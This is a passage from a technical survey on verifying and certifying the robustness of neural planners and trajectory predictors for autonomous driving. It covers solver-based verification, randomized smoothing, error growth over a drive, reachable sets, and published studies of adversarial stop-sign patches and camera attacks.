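Unlike a search for failures, a certificate guarantees that a property holds for every input change up to a given size. The two main ways to get one are exact verification and randomized smoothing. Exact verification uses a solver to check whether any allowed input breaks the property. Its guarantee applies to the network itself, but it becomes very slow as networks grow. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and combines the results. It works for networks of any size, but its guarantee applies only to the combined output.

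### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A network of ReLU units is a set of linear equations with an on-off switch at each unit. To these equations, Katz and colleagues add the range of allowed inputs and the negation of the property they want to prove. Any solution a solver finds is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that no solution exists, the property holds for every allowed input.

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, give a small network that shows the steps. It has two inputs, a and b:

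h₁ = max(0, a + 0.5b)

h₂ = max(0, b − 0.5a)

y = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

Suppose y is a steering command, a and b can each be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and the tester wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.13. The solver looks for an input with y > 0.13, one case at a time:

- If h₁ and h₂ are both active, b is at least 0.5a and y is at most 1.5a − 0.5b, which cannot exceed 1.25a, or 0.125.
- If only h₁ is active, b is at most 0.5a and y = a + 0.5b, which again cannot exceed 0.125.
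- If h₁ is inactive, y is zero.

No case reaches 0.13, so the property holds. If the limit were 0.12, the solver would return a = 0.1 and b = 0.05 as a counterexample.

With n ReLU units there can be 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, delays splitting the problem into cases and first looks for units that cannot switch within the allowed range. Its running time still varies widely. At one input to their aircraft network, Reluplex took 5 seconds to find a change in score of at least 0.01 and about two hours to find one of at least 0.02. Proving that no change reached 0.03 took 10.6 hours on one machine and 2.5 hours on five.

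Approximation is faster but can fail to prove a true property. In the small network, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.15. A program that uses only these two ranges can't rule out y = 0.15, so it can't prove the limit of 0.13.

The global version uses two copies of the network. Suppose a and b range from −1 to 1, and each differs by at most 0.1 between the copies. The output can then change by at most 0.2, but bounding each copy separately gives a limit of 1.5. Wang and colleagues also track the difference between the copies at every unit, which lowers the bound to 0.275. Neither of the exact methods they tried finished within 24 hours on a network with 64 hidden units. Their approximate method took 3.5 hours on a network with 5,824 units, and its bounds were less than three times the largest change that an attack found.

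They used the method on a simulated cruise control, in which a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from a camera image of 24 by 48 pixels. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, they proved that the estimate changes by at most 0.057, on a scale where safe distances run from 0.5 to 1.9. The network's ordinary error can add another 0.073. The total of 0.130 is below the 0.14 that the controller can tolerate, so the car keeps a safe distance. However, 0.073 is the largest error on a set of recorded images, so the conclusion assumes that the error on new images is no larger.

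### A highway network and a parking controller

Few studies have applied solvers to a network that chooses a car's movements. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) verified a highway-driving network with 84 inputs, which describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles on each side and the road. The network outputs a suggested motion, such as slowing slightly and moving to the left lane, and the property to be verified was a limit on the sideways speed of that motion. Several networks trained on the same data differed in whether they satisfied the limit, so a proof for one network does not apply to a retrained version.

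In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used Marabou, a solver that includes a later version of Reluplex, to check the robustness of a parking controller. The controller had learned to park by trial and error in the CARLA simulator and succeeded in 96% of attempts. It takes in 61 lidar distance readings and some vehicle signals, over five successive frames, and outputs throttle, brake, steering and reverse.

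The researchers picked three moments from successful runs: one with a car on either side of the parking space, one with a car close behind, and one with two cars on the left. For each moment they defined two dangerous outputs. One was hard acceleration to the left, with throttle of at least 0.9, steering of −0.75 or lower and almost no braking. Without noise, the controller produced none of the six dangerous outputs.

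They then added noise to the lidar readings and ran each test 1,000 times. Gaussian noise shifted the readings by random amounts, and "pixel" noise replaced some of them, as rain or a broken sensor might. With Gaussian noise, the controller accelerated hard to the left in 11% of cases. Above a noise level of about 0.6, violations became rarer because the car more often stayed where it was. Bellotti and colleagues suggest that the controller had learned from collision penalties in training to move only when it was safe. Alternatively, strong noise may have pushed the readings outside the range used in training, where the network may just happen to keep the car still. A stationary car satisfies all six constraints, so the drop in violations doesn't show that the controller parked better.

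Although the study used a solver, it doesn't prove robustness to noise. Bellotti and colleagues leave ranges of inputs to future work, so each query apparently fixed the input to a single lidar record. If so, the solver gives the same answer as running the network once. The 1,000 noisy runs are a random sample, and even a test with no violations would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A certificate would require a single query that lets all 305 lidar readings vary within an interval.

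### Limits of scale

In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) say that verification tools can handle at most a few hundred neurons, while the planners they study often have millions. They therefore leave the planner unverified and certify a small network that follows trajectories sampled from it. This shows that the vehicle can follow those trajectories safely, but not that the planner would choose similar ones after a small change to the scene.

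The number of neurons is only a rough guide to difficulty. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists test problems for a network with 138 million parameters, but some of them allow only one pixel to change. The list also includes problems whether or not a program solved them. The competition's vision transformers, a type of network common in current driving systems, had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Their designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify.

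One of the competition's driving problems has only five inputs: the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that describe the surroundings. One network generates a camera image of the vehicle from these inputs, and another estimates the distance from that image. The solver treats the two as a single network with up to 68 million parameters. A proof covers only images that the first network can generate, a limit similar to that of Girard-Satabin and colleagues' proposal to include the simulator in the property.

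### How randomized smoothing limits change

The score-margin bound needs no solver, but for deep networks it is usually too loose. Bouzidi and colleagues derive a similar bound on how far a planned trajectory can move. Nothing in their bound reduces a change after it passes the image encoder, so they suggest, among other things, training the encoder to respond less strongly to input changes.

Randomized smoothing gets a known limit without retraining. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, runs the network many times, and combines the outputs. Suppose an output has some property, such as "the pedestrian stays on the pavement", in a share p of the noisy runs. After any input change with an L₂ size of at most r, the share is still at least

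Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p = 0.95, σ = 0.5 metres and r = 0.25 metres, the calculation is:

1. Φ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 1.645
2. 1.645 − 0.25/0.5 = 1.145
3. Φ(1.145) ≈ 0.87

In at least 87% of the runs, the network therefore still predicts that the pedestrian stays on the pavement. The formula works for any network because changing the input only moves the cloud of noisy inputs by r, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The worst case is a property that holds on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the change in input.

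A classifier that returns the most common label can't change its output while that label's share stays above one half. This gives a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), or 0.82 metres in the example. Paths don't have labels, so the certificate instead gives a region that the smoothed path cannot leave.

The radius applies to the input as a whole. For a pedestrian's last nine positions, a radius of 0.1 metres allows one position to be wrong by 10 centimetres, or all nine by 3.3 centimetres each.

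### Mean and median bounds

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, certify each predicted coordinate separately and compare two ways of combining the noisy outputs. The mean requires a lowest possible value l and a highest possible value u. If m is the mean of the noisy outputs, then after any change of size up to R the smoothed output lies between

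l + (u − l) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − R/σ) and l + (u − l) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + R/σ), where q = (m − l)/(u − l)

Suppose a coordinate can range from −10 to 10 metres, its mean is 2 metres, and R/σ is 0.5. Then q is 0.6, and the bounds are −1.9 and 5.5 metres. The bounds would be the same if every noisy run had returned exactly 2 metres, because the formula uses only the coordinate's mean and allowed range.

The median needs no such range. Its bounds are the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) quantiles of the noisy outputs. With R/σ = 0.5, these are the 31% and 69% quantiles. If every run returned 2 metres, both bounds would be 2 metres. This explains why the median gave much narrower bounds in the experiments.

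Bahari and colleagues tested three pedestrian predictors on data from crowded public places. Each predictor took nine positions as input and forecast the next twelve, which span 4.8 seconds. The certified change was R = 0.1 metres, and σ ranged from 0.08 to 0.4. Each forecast used 100 noisy runs. The table shows the error in the last predicted position and the share of forecasts that collide with another person. The "certified" figures assume the worst point within the bounds.

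| Predictor | Error, original | Error, smoothed | Certified error | Collisions, smoothed | Certified collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly here, but the bounds are wide for driving. When the noise level was set so that the average error was 1.21 metres, the last predicted position could still move by up to 0.77 metres for EqMotion and 1.1 metres for D-Pool. More noise narrows the bounds but makes the forecast less accurate. Filtering the noisy inputs before prediction also narrows the bounds, and at an error of 1.2 metres it reduced EqMotion's from 1.20 to 0.78 metres.

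The bounds are also slightly less certain than "guaranteed" implies, because the published algorithm takes the quantiles directly from 100 runs without allowing for sampling error. To be 95% sure of the lower bound at R/σ = 0.5, a tester would have to use about the 23rd lowest value instead of the 31st.

### Certifying closeness to the true path

*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turns the path back into a yes-or-no question, so that the simpler radius formula applies. It calls a forecast safe if its average distance from the path the pedestrian really took is at most s. If a share p of the noisy runs is safe, at least half of them remain safe after any change to the input smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). Bahari and colleagues instead compare the output with the model's own forecast.

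Many predictors return several possible futures. TrajRS can require either that the best of them is safe or that practically all are. Zhang and colleagues tested the first requirement on 500 samples from each of two pedestrian datasets, with 10,000 noisy runs per sample. On the dataset measured in metres, they used σ from 0.1 to 1.0 and s = 2. The effect on accuracy depended on the predictor. At σ = 1.0, the average error of the best forecast fell from 0.27 to 0.21 metres for MID but rose from 0.21 to 0.59 metres for MemoNet.

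The requirement for all forecasts is much harder to meet. On one example with σ = 0.3, Trajectron++ and MID had a certified radius of 0.73 at s = 2, but AgentFormer and MemoNet had none. At s = 3, AgentFormer reached 0.25 and MemoNet 0.17. Because 0.73 is close to the most that 1,000 runs can certify at this noise level, Trajectron++ and MID may be robust to larger perturbations than this radius indicates.

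A safety threshold of 2 metres is generous, since that distance can separate a pedestrian on the pavement from one in the road. The certificate also covers the share of safe runs and doesn't directly cover the single representative forecast that the method returns. Most importantly, nobody knows the true path until the pedestrian has walked it, so TrajRS can rate a predictor on recorded data but can't certify a forecast while the car is driving. The same applies to Bahari and colleagues' results for predictors that output several futures, because those results certify whichever future turned out closest to the true path.

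### Smoothing as a defence

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much smoothing helps against actual attacks, without computing certificates. The recordings came from German roundabouts and from a driving simulator in which a car turns left across oncoming traffic. The attacks shifted the recorded path by up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre while keeping it physically possible. The smoothed forecast was the mean of 20 noisy runs. Noise was added either to the recorded positions or to the acceleration and steering behind them, and the second method keeps the noisy paths realistic.

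The table gives the average error in metres for the lowest noise level, σ = 0.25 metres, without retraining.

| Predictor and data | No attack: original | Position noise | Control noise | 1 m attack: original | Position noise | Control noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 6.34 | 2.71 | 4.88 |
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.06 | 2.02 | 2.56 |
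| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 | 1.50 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1.64 | 0.57 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.16 | 2.95 | 2.72 | 1.43 |

Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing makes predictions more robust with at most a marginal loss of accuracy. This fairly describes ADAPT with control noise. For Trajectron++, however, the error without an attack nearly tripled on roundabouts, and smoothing barely helped against the strongest attack on left turns. Control noise of 1 metre even raised its error on roundabouts under the weakest attack from 5.0 to 10.6 metres. Training Trajectron++ on noisy data helped a great deal, reducing its error under the strongest attack to 1.1 metres with control noise of 0.25 metres.

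### When the average of two paths is no path

Combining noisy outputs can produce an unrealistic path, a problem that doesn't arise with labels. Suppose an oncoming car may either drive 12 metres further across a junction or wait where it is. If half of the noisy forecasts predict that it will go and half that it will wait, their mean is a path that stops after 6 metres, in the middle of the junction. No driver would stop there, and the original predictor wouldn't have forecast it.

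Smoothing a planner by averaging its outputs over Gaussian noise can introduce collisions that the original planner didn't have. With the obstacle in the middle of the 7-metre road, the car can pass it at 1.45 or 5.55 metres from the left edge, but the mean of the two is 3.5 metres, where the obstacle is. The averaging also makes the output a continuous function of the obstacle's position, and a continuous planner that never stops has to hit the obstacle in some scenes.

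The median falls on one side of the obstacle, but the certificate shows that this choice is fragile. If 40% of the noisy plans pass at 1.45 metres and 60% at 5.55, the median is 5.55. With R/σ = 0.5, the certified interval runs from 1.45 to 5.55 metres and contains the obstacle. The interval is narrow only when the smaller group has less than 31% of the plans.

Another method, α-smoothing, discards a share α of the values from each end of the range and takes the mean of the rest. This protects against a few extreme outputs but not against outputs that form two large groups. With 30 runs and α = 0.2, 18 values remain. If each is one of the two passing positions, their mean is one of 19 evenly spaced positions, most of them too close to the obstacle.

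### Clustered smoothing

Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, keep the groups apart:

1. Run the model on many noisy inputs.
2. Sort the outputs into clusters, such as "go" and "wait".
3. In each cluster, discard the extreme values of every coordinate and average the rest.
4. Return one of these averages at random, with a probability equal to its cluster's share of the outputs.

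The certificate gives a minimum probability that the output stays within a set of boxes, one around each cluster, after any input change up to r. Trimming makes this possible. If a cluster has 20 outputs and α is 0.2, the method drops the 4 highest and 4 lowest values of each coordinate. As long as no more than 4 outputs are outside the box, the average of the remaining values must be inside it.

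The share of outputs in each cluster can still change. If 60% of the outputs are in the "wait" cluster and r/σ is 0.5, the formula for p allows this share to fall to 40% or rise to 77%. The certificate can therefore hold while the more likely behaviour switches from "wait" to "go".

Figueiredo and colleagues tested the method on 200 left-turn situations from the same driving simulator. A simulated car went ahead if the forecast gave a probability above 95% that the other driver would wait. They counted the decision as risky if the other driver in fact went too. The rates were:

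- 2.5% with clustered smoothing
- 7.5% with the plain mean
- 16.5% with α-smoothing

The plain mean and α-smoothing merged the two behaviours and often predicted too confidently that the other driver would wait. α-smoothing probably did worst because it discards a minority of "go" forecasts as if they were errors. The rates correspond to 5, 15 and 33 situations, so the differences are large even for a small test. But the measure favours cautious methods because it doesn't count needless waits. The researchers had also told the method to look for two behaviours, whereas at an unfamiliar junction a clustering program would have to find them.

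On the same data, clustered smoothing stayed 27% closer than α-smoothing to the distribution of the original noisy forecasts, by a standard distance measure. It therefore distorts the predictor less, but its forecasts are not necessarily more accurate.

In the other test, which concerned a vehicle's own actions, a simulated quadrotor had to fly to a target through one of two gaps between obstacles. In 100 flights, it crashed 36 times with its original controller, 41 times with α-smoothing, which steered it between the gaps, and 10 times with clustered smoothing. The guarantee for clustered smoothing covers each control step separately. Because the method picks a cluster at random at each step, it does not prevent the vehicle from switching gaps on the way.

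### From forecasts to a planner's decision

Most of the smoothing results concern forecasts of where other road users will go. Even if a forecast stays within its certified bounds, the planner can change its decision. For example, the planner that keeps 1.0 metre from a parked van stops if the van seems 0.5 metres closer than it is. If the same planner had to pass a pedestrian, a forecast that could move by 0.77 metres would be too unstable to guarantee its decision. A guarantee would require proof that the planner makes the same decision for every forecast within the bounds.

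A tester could also smooth the planner directly by running it repeatedly with noise added to the obstacles' positions and taking a majority vote on which side to pass. The method would then return one of the planner's own trajectories for that side, rather than an average. If at least 95% of the plans passed on the left with noise of 0.25 metres, the decision could not change for any total position error below 0.41 metres. When both sides are about equally good, neither would have a clear majority, and the planner would need a fallback such as stopping. The returned trajectory would also need a collision check, because the guarantee covers only the choice of side.

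A smoothing certificate would still not cover the scene changes in Decictor, such as an added cone, because smoothing only limits the effect of small shifts in numbers already in the input. A solver could in principle search all cone positions outside the strip the car needs for one that changes the decision, but the planner would have to be small enough to verify and take a list of objects as input.

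Computing time is another obstacle. Bahari and colleagues ran a pedestrian predictor 100 times in just under 0.1 seconds on one graphics card. A car that makes ten plans per second would have to run its whole planner 1,000 times per second to get 100 runs for each plan.

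## From a single plan to the path the car drives

A classifier labels an image once, but a planner replans many times during a drive. Each plan moves the car, which changes the input to the next plan. A limit on how far one plan can shift therefore doesn't by itself limit how far the driven path can shift.

### Errors that fade and errors that grow

Let the error be the distance between the car and the place where it would have been without the input change. At each step, part of the error carries over from the step before, and the changed input can add a little more:

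error(next) ≤ ρ × error(now) + d

Here d is the most that the changed input can move the car in one step, and ρ describes what the planner, the controller and the vehicle together do with an existing error. If the car steers back towards its original path and removes a tenth of the error at each step, ρ is 0.9. If ρ is above 1, errors grow even without new disturbances. For a car that starts with no error, the limit after n steps is

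error(n) ≤ d × (1 − ρⁿ) / (1 − ρ)

or simply n × d when ρ is exactly 1. The table gives this limit for d = 1 centimetre and ten steps per second.

| ρ | After 1 second | After 5 seconds | After 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm | just under 10 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |
| 1.05 | 12.6 cm | 2.1 m | 26 m |

With ρ = 0.9, the error stays below 10 centimetres however long the drive lasts. Raising ρ to 1.05 adds only 6 centimetres to the error limit after one second, so a short test can easily miss the difference, but after five seconds the limit is more than half the width of a lane.

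A certificate for a single plan can supply d, and only the part of the plan that the car follows before replanning matters. A plan that drifts steadily and is 60 centimetres off course after 3 seconds is only 2 centimetres off after the first tenth of a second. However, the certificate has to hold everywhere the error can take the car, which with ρ = 0.9 is every position within 10 centimetres of the original path.

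The decision also has to stay the same. On the 7-metre road, a planner near its switching point can respond to a 1-centimetre position error by moving its path 4.1 metres to the other side of the obstacle, a jump too large for any ρ close to 1.

### Small training errors and large driving errors

Many learned planners copy recorded human driving, and a low error on the recordings does not ensure that ρ is below 1. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study this problem for any system whose states and actions are continuous quantities. They call a system stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

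change in state after t steps ≤ C × ρᵗ × initial change + Σ C × ρᵗ⁻ᵏ × change in action at step k

With C = 1, this is the earlier formula applied t times. A larger C lets an error grow briefly before it fades, as when a car has to turn before it can correct its sideways position.

If the learned model and the vehicle together form a stable system, the error in driving is at most (2 + L) × C/(1 − ρ) times the model's total error on the recordings, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 30 for a drive of any length.

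The main theorem shows that training on recordings cannot guarantee this stability. In the tasks that Simchowitz and colleagues construct, the vehicle is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, and the expert's actions are smooth and predictable. But for every training method that produces smooth, deterministic models, the driving error on at least one of these tasks grows in proportion to 1.05ᴴ over H steps, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the model is. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130.

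The proof uses two systems that cannot be told apart from the recordings. Each system has an expert whose corrections stabilise it but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it would not reproduce the expert's actions. A model that imitates the expert well therefore makes errors grow in at least one system.

This is a worst-case result, and driving may not be one of the bad cases. The proof relies on the learner not knowing how the vehicle responds to commands, but engineers know this fairly well for a car. However, a car is less stable than the systems in the theorem. If the steering wheel is held straight, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a heading error of 1 degree drifts sideways by 17 centimetres every second and does not return to its path on its own.

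When Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated one of their difficult systems, plain imitation accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing noise from random numbers, did better, and it improved further when it executed four or eight actions at a time without using new input. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) attributes the benefit of these "chunks" to their stabilising effect. It also shows that adding noise to the expert's actions during recording provides the examples of recovery that the model needs.

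Executing actions in chunks delays a car's reactions. At ten actions per second, a car running a chunk of eight drives for 0.8 seconds without reacting, which is 8 metres at 10 metres per second.

### Stop signs that disappear for a few frames

A disturbance that looks serious in single frames may have no effect on the drive. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested printed patterns that hide stop signs from object detectors. They filmed altered signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. They then simulated a driving system with an object tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and standard controllers, and randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output at the measured rates.

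The five combinations of pattern and detector hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, but the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each tested speed between 25 and 35 miles per hour. The tracker kept tracking the sign through the missed frames, and the patterns worked worst at close range. For example, one detector still found the sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before the car had to start braking from 30 miles per hour.

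The tracker helps so much because, with Apollo's settings, it drops an object only after six consecutive misses. If the detector misses the sign in 60% of frames, and each miss is independent, the probability that it misses six given frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. At a miss rate of 98%, the probability is about 89%.

Wang and colleagues then designed patterns for the distances at which the car must detect the sign. Their method, SysAdv, raised the rate of stop-line violations by around 70 percentage points on average. The overall share of missed frames is a poor measure of the danger. For one detector, it rose from 41% to 62%, while violations at 35 miles per hour rose from 0% to 100%.

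The first experiment found no violations in ten runs, but that result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Deleting frames independently probably overstates the tracker's performance, because consecutive frames look alike and real misses tend to cluster. Gentler braking also weakened the protection. At 3.4 instead of 6 metres per second squared, one of the original patterns caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Even without the new method, an older pattern printed on a T-shirt to hide a pedestrian led to collisions in 47% of runs.

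### Hostile traffic and attacked cameras

Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, tested two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, against a vehicle that tries to cause a collision. They ran each of about 500 recorded traffic segments twice. In the first run, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements while the model drove. A prediction model then proposed 32 trajectories for one nearby vehicle. The researchers chose the one that best combined plausibility, smoothness and an early collision with the path the driving model had just taken, and the vehicle followed it in the second run. An image generator turned the simulated traffic into camera images, and the driving models replanned twice per second.

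| Measure (1 is best) | UniAD, normal | UniAD, hostile | VAD, normal | VAD, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments completed | 0.867 | 0.398 | 0.806 | 0.408 |
| Collision avoidance | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| Staying on the road | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| Overall driving score | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |

The hostile vehicle cut the number of completed segments by about half, although the models stayed on the road as well as before. Replanning did not prevent this drop. But the experiment doesn't show that small errors grew over time, since the hostile vehicle was a large and lasting change. Some of the collisions may also have been unavoidable. A metric like MPrISM, which checks whether the car could have avoided a collision, could separate those from planning failures.

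The absolute scores are less reliable than the differences because the models saw generated images. UniAD's object detection score was 37.9 on real images and 18.5 on generated ones. The two runs being compared used the same generator, so image quality alone can't explain the drop between them.

Camera attacks are closer to the pixel changes in the classifier definitions. DERAIL measured their effect on single plans, while *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) measured it as the car kept driving. *AD²* tested two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route in CARLA with 20 steps per second. The attacks simulated blur from sound waves that shake the camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and faint pixel changes that make an object detector report objects that aren't there. The other sensors, including lidar, worked normally.

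The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each collision or traffic violation. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. Interfuser lost points because it stopped needlessly and ran out of time. The table shows some of the scores under attack.

| System and attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
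| Transfuser, blur | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
| Transfuser, false objects (weaker setting) | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60 |
| Transfuser, strong interference | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser, blur | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| Interfuser, strong interference | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

Under continuous blur, both systems left their lanes and got stuck, and Transfuser had 11 collisions on the way. Sahu and colleagues conclude that even attacking every 11th frame, about twice per second, can destabilise driving. In the blur test at that rate, Transfuser had two collisions, but its average distance from the lane centre was 0.22 metres, compared with 0.23 without an attack. A tester who compared only this average would have missed the effect.

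The results for interference are much harder to interpret. Attacking every fourth frame left Transfuser with a perfect score, while attacking every 11th reduced it to 21.6. Interfuser did better under some attacks than without any. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on whether the distortion covers something important at a critical moment, but chance would explain the results equally well. The scores match the penalties for whole numbers of incidents, such as 0.6 × 0.6 for two collisions with vehicles, so each probably comes from a single run. One more collision with a vehicle would cut a score by 40%. The near-total failure under continuous blur is still convincing, but most of the other results are too uncertain to rank.

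### The same scenario twice

Simulators often give different results for identical inputs. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues repeated vehicle and pedestrian scenarios in CARLA with the same actions each time. Positions deviated from the mean path by up to 59 centimetres. They considered deviations of up to 1 centimetre acceptable, which CARLA achieved only when the computer ran at no more than 75% of its capacity and the simulation stopped at the first collision. The causes they discuss include time steps of varying length and parallel tasks that finish in a different order.

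The effect of the deviation depends on its direction. At 10 metres per second, 59 centimetres along the road is a delay of 0.06 seconds, but 59 centimetres sideways would be enough to hit a cone that the car should pass with 55 centimetres to spare.

A planner in the loop can add its own variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes how timing differences and models that sample their actions at random lead to different commands, which then change later inputs. Estimates of how often this affects a test result vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports inconsistent outcomes for 1% to 5% of test cases, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) summarises work by Osikowicz and colleagues, who found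 that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA may be affected.

A change to a scene is responsible for a different path only if the difference exceeds this natural spread. A tester can check this as follows:

1. Run the seed scenario five times and the changed scenario five times, under the same conditions.
2. Measure the distance between every two paths with the measure that the consistency check uses.
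3. Subtract the average distance within the two groups from the average distance between them.
4. Repeat the calculation for every other way of dividing the ten paths into two groups of five.

There are 126 such divisions. If the real division gives the largest result, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/126, or 0.8%. With three runs of each scenario there are only 10 divisions, so the probability can't fall below 10%. If the output is a decision, the tester can compare how often it occurs in the seed runs and the changed runs. A lane change in two of ten seed runs and three of ten changed runs is no evidence of an effect.

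The runs must be new, because Decictor keeps the scenarios with the largest deviations and some of those deviations may be luck. Repeating its roughly 64 flagged scenarios and six seeds five times each would take about six and a half hours of simulation, compared with 24 hours for the search. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns of a similar weakness, that a search that evaluates each test on only one simulator may favour unreliable tests. It proposes running tests on two simulators and prioritising results on which they agree.

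Fixing the simulator's time step and random seed reduces the variation it adds to the results. The planner's own randomness should stay in the test if the planner will also be random on the road.

### Reachable sets

Repeated runs cannot rule out a rare failure. A proof over many steps uses reachable sets, which contain every state the vehicle could be in at each moment, given a range of starting states and disturbances. If no set touches an obstacle, no allowed disturbance can cause a collision. The limits in the table of ρ values are a simple case, in which the set is an interval around the original path.

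Exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so programs use larger shapes that contain them, and the excess can build up. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step, and the program replaces its current shape with an upright box after each turn. Each new box is 1.41 times as wide as the last. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true set, which has not grown.

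Nath and colleagues keep this excess small by certifying only the small network that follows the plans, not the large planner. This network's input is the gap between the vehicle's state and the next few points of a fixed plan. For each time step, their method, SaGe-MP, computes a box that contains every state the vehicle could reach. It accepts the plan if all the boxes avoid the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal.

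The steering network usually has two layers of eight units. With a network of 756 units, the computed sets grew without limit, although the simulated paths stayed close together.

In a test with a simulated quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane, 78.5% of 126 plans from a diffusion planner were safe without feedback, and 94.4% were safe when the small network steered. SaGe-MP reached 100%, partly because it discards every plan it can't certify. The advantage of reachable sets over sampling was clearest in another quadcopter test, where a million random simulations produced only seven collisions. The reachable set showed the risk immediately because it overlapped the obstacle, though an overlap alone doesn't prove that a collision is possible.

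The guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are exact, that the starting state and the disturbances stay within known limits, and that the plan remains fixed for a set number of steps, usually 100. The vehicles were quadcopters and wheeled robots among static obstacles, not road cars in traffic. Certifying a plan took about two minutes for the planar quadcopter and 36 minutes for a three-dimensional one, so the method certifies a library of plans in advance. During operation, the planner proposes a plan and the vehicle follows the most similar one in the library. A small change in the scene can still switch the vehicle to a different certified plan.

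Faster tools could bring such calculations into the planning loop. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, Shen and Chou (2026) compute reachable sets about 100 times faster than an existing tool in one comparison. Their planner computes a set for each candidate sequence of actions and penalises sequences whose sets are large or unsafe. They also train networks to keep the sets small. In drone tests over horizons up to five times longer than in their main tests, 42% of the sets for continuous motion still became infinitely large. Splitting the starting range into smaller parts reduced this to 24%.

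Shen and Chou state that the guarantees hold for the learned model of the vehicle, so any error in that model must be accounted for separately. Each set also assumes a fixed sequence of actions, but the planner chooses a new one a moment later. A proof for the whole drive would have to cover every plan the planner might choose from every state in the set. For a large learned planner, that means verifying the network, which SaGe-MP leaves out.
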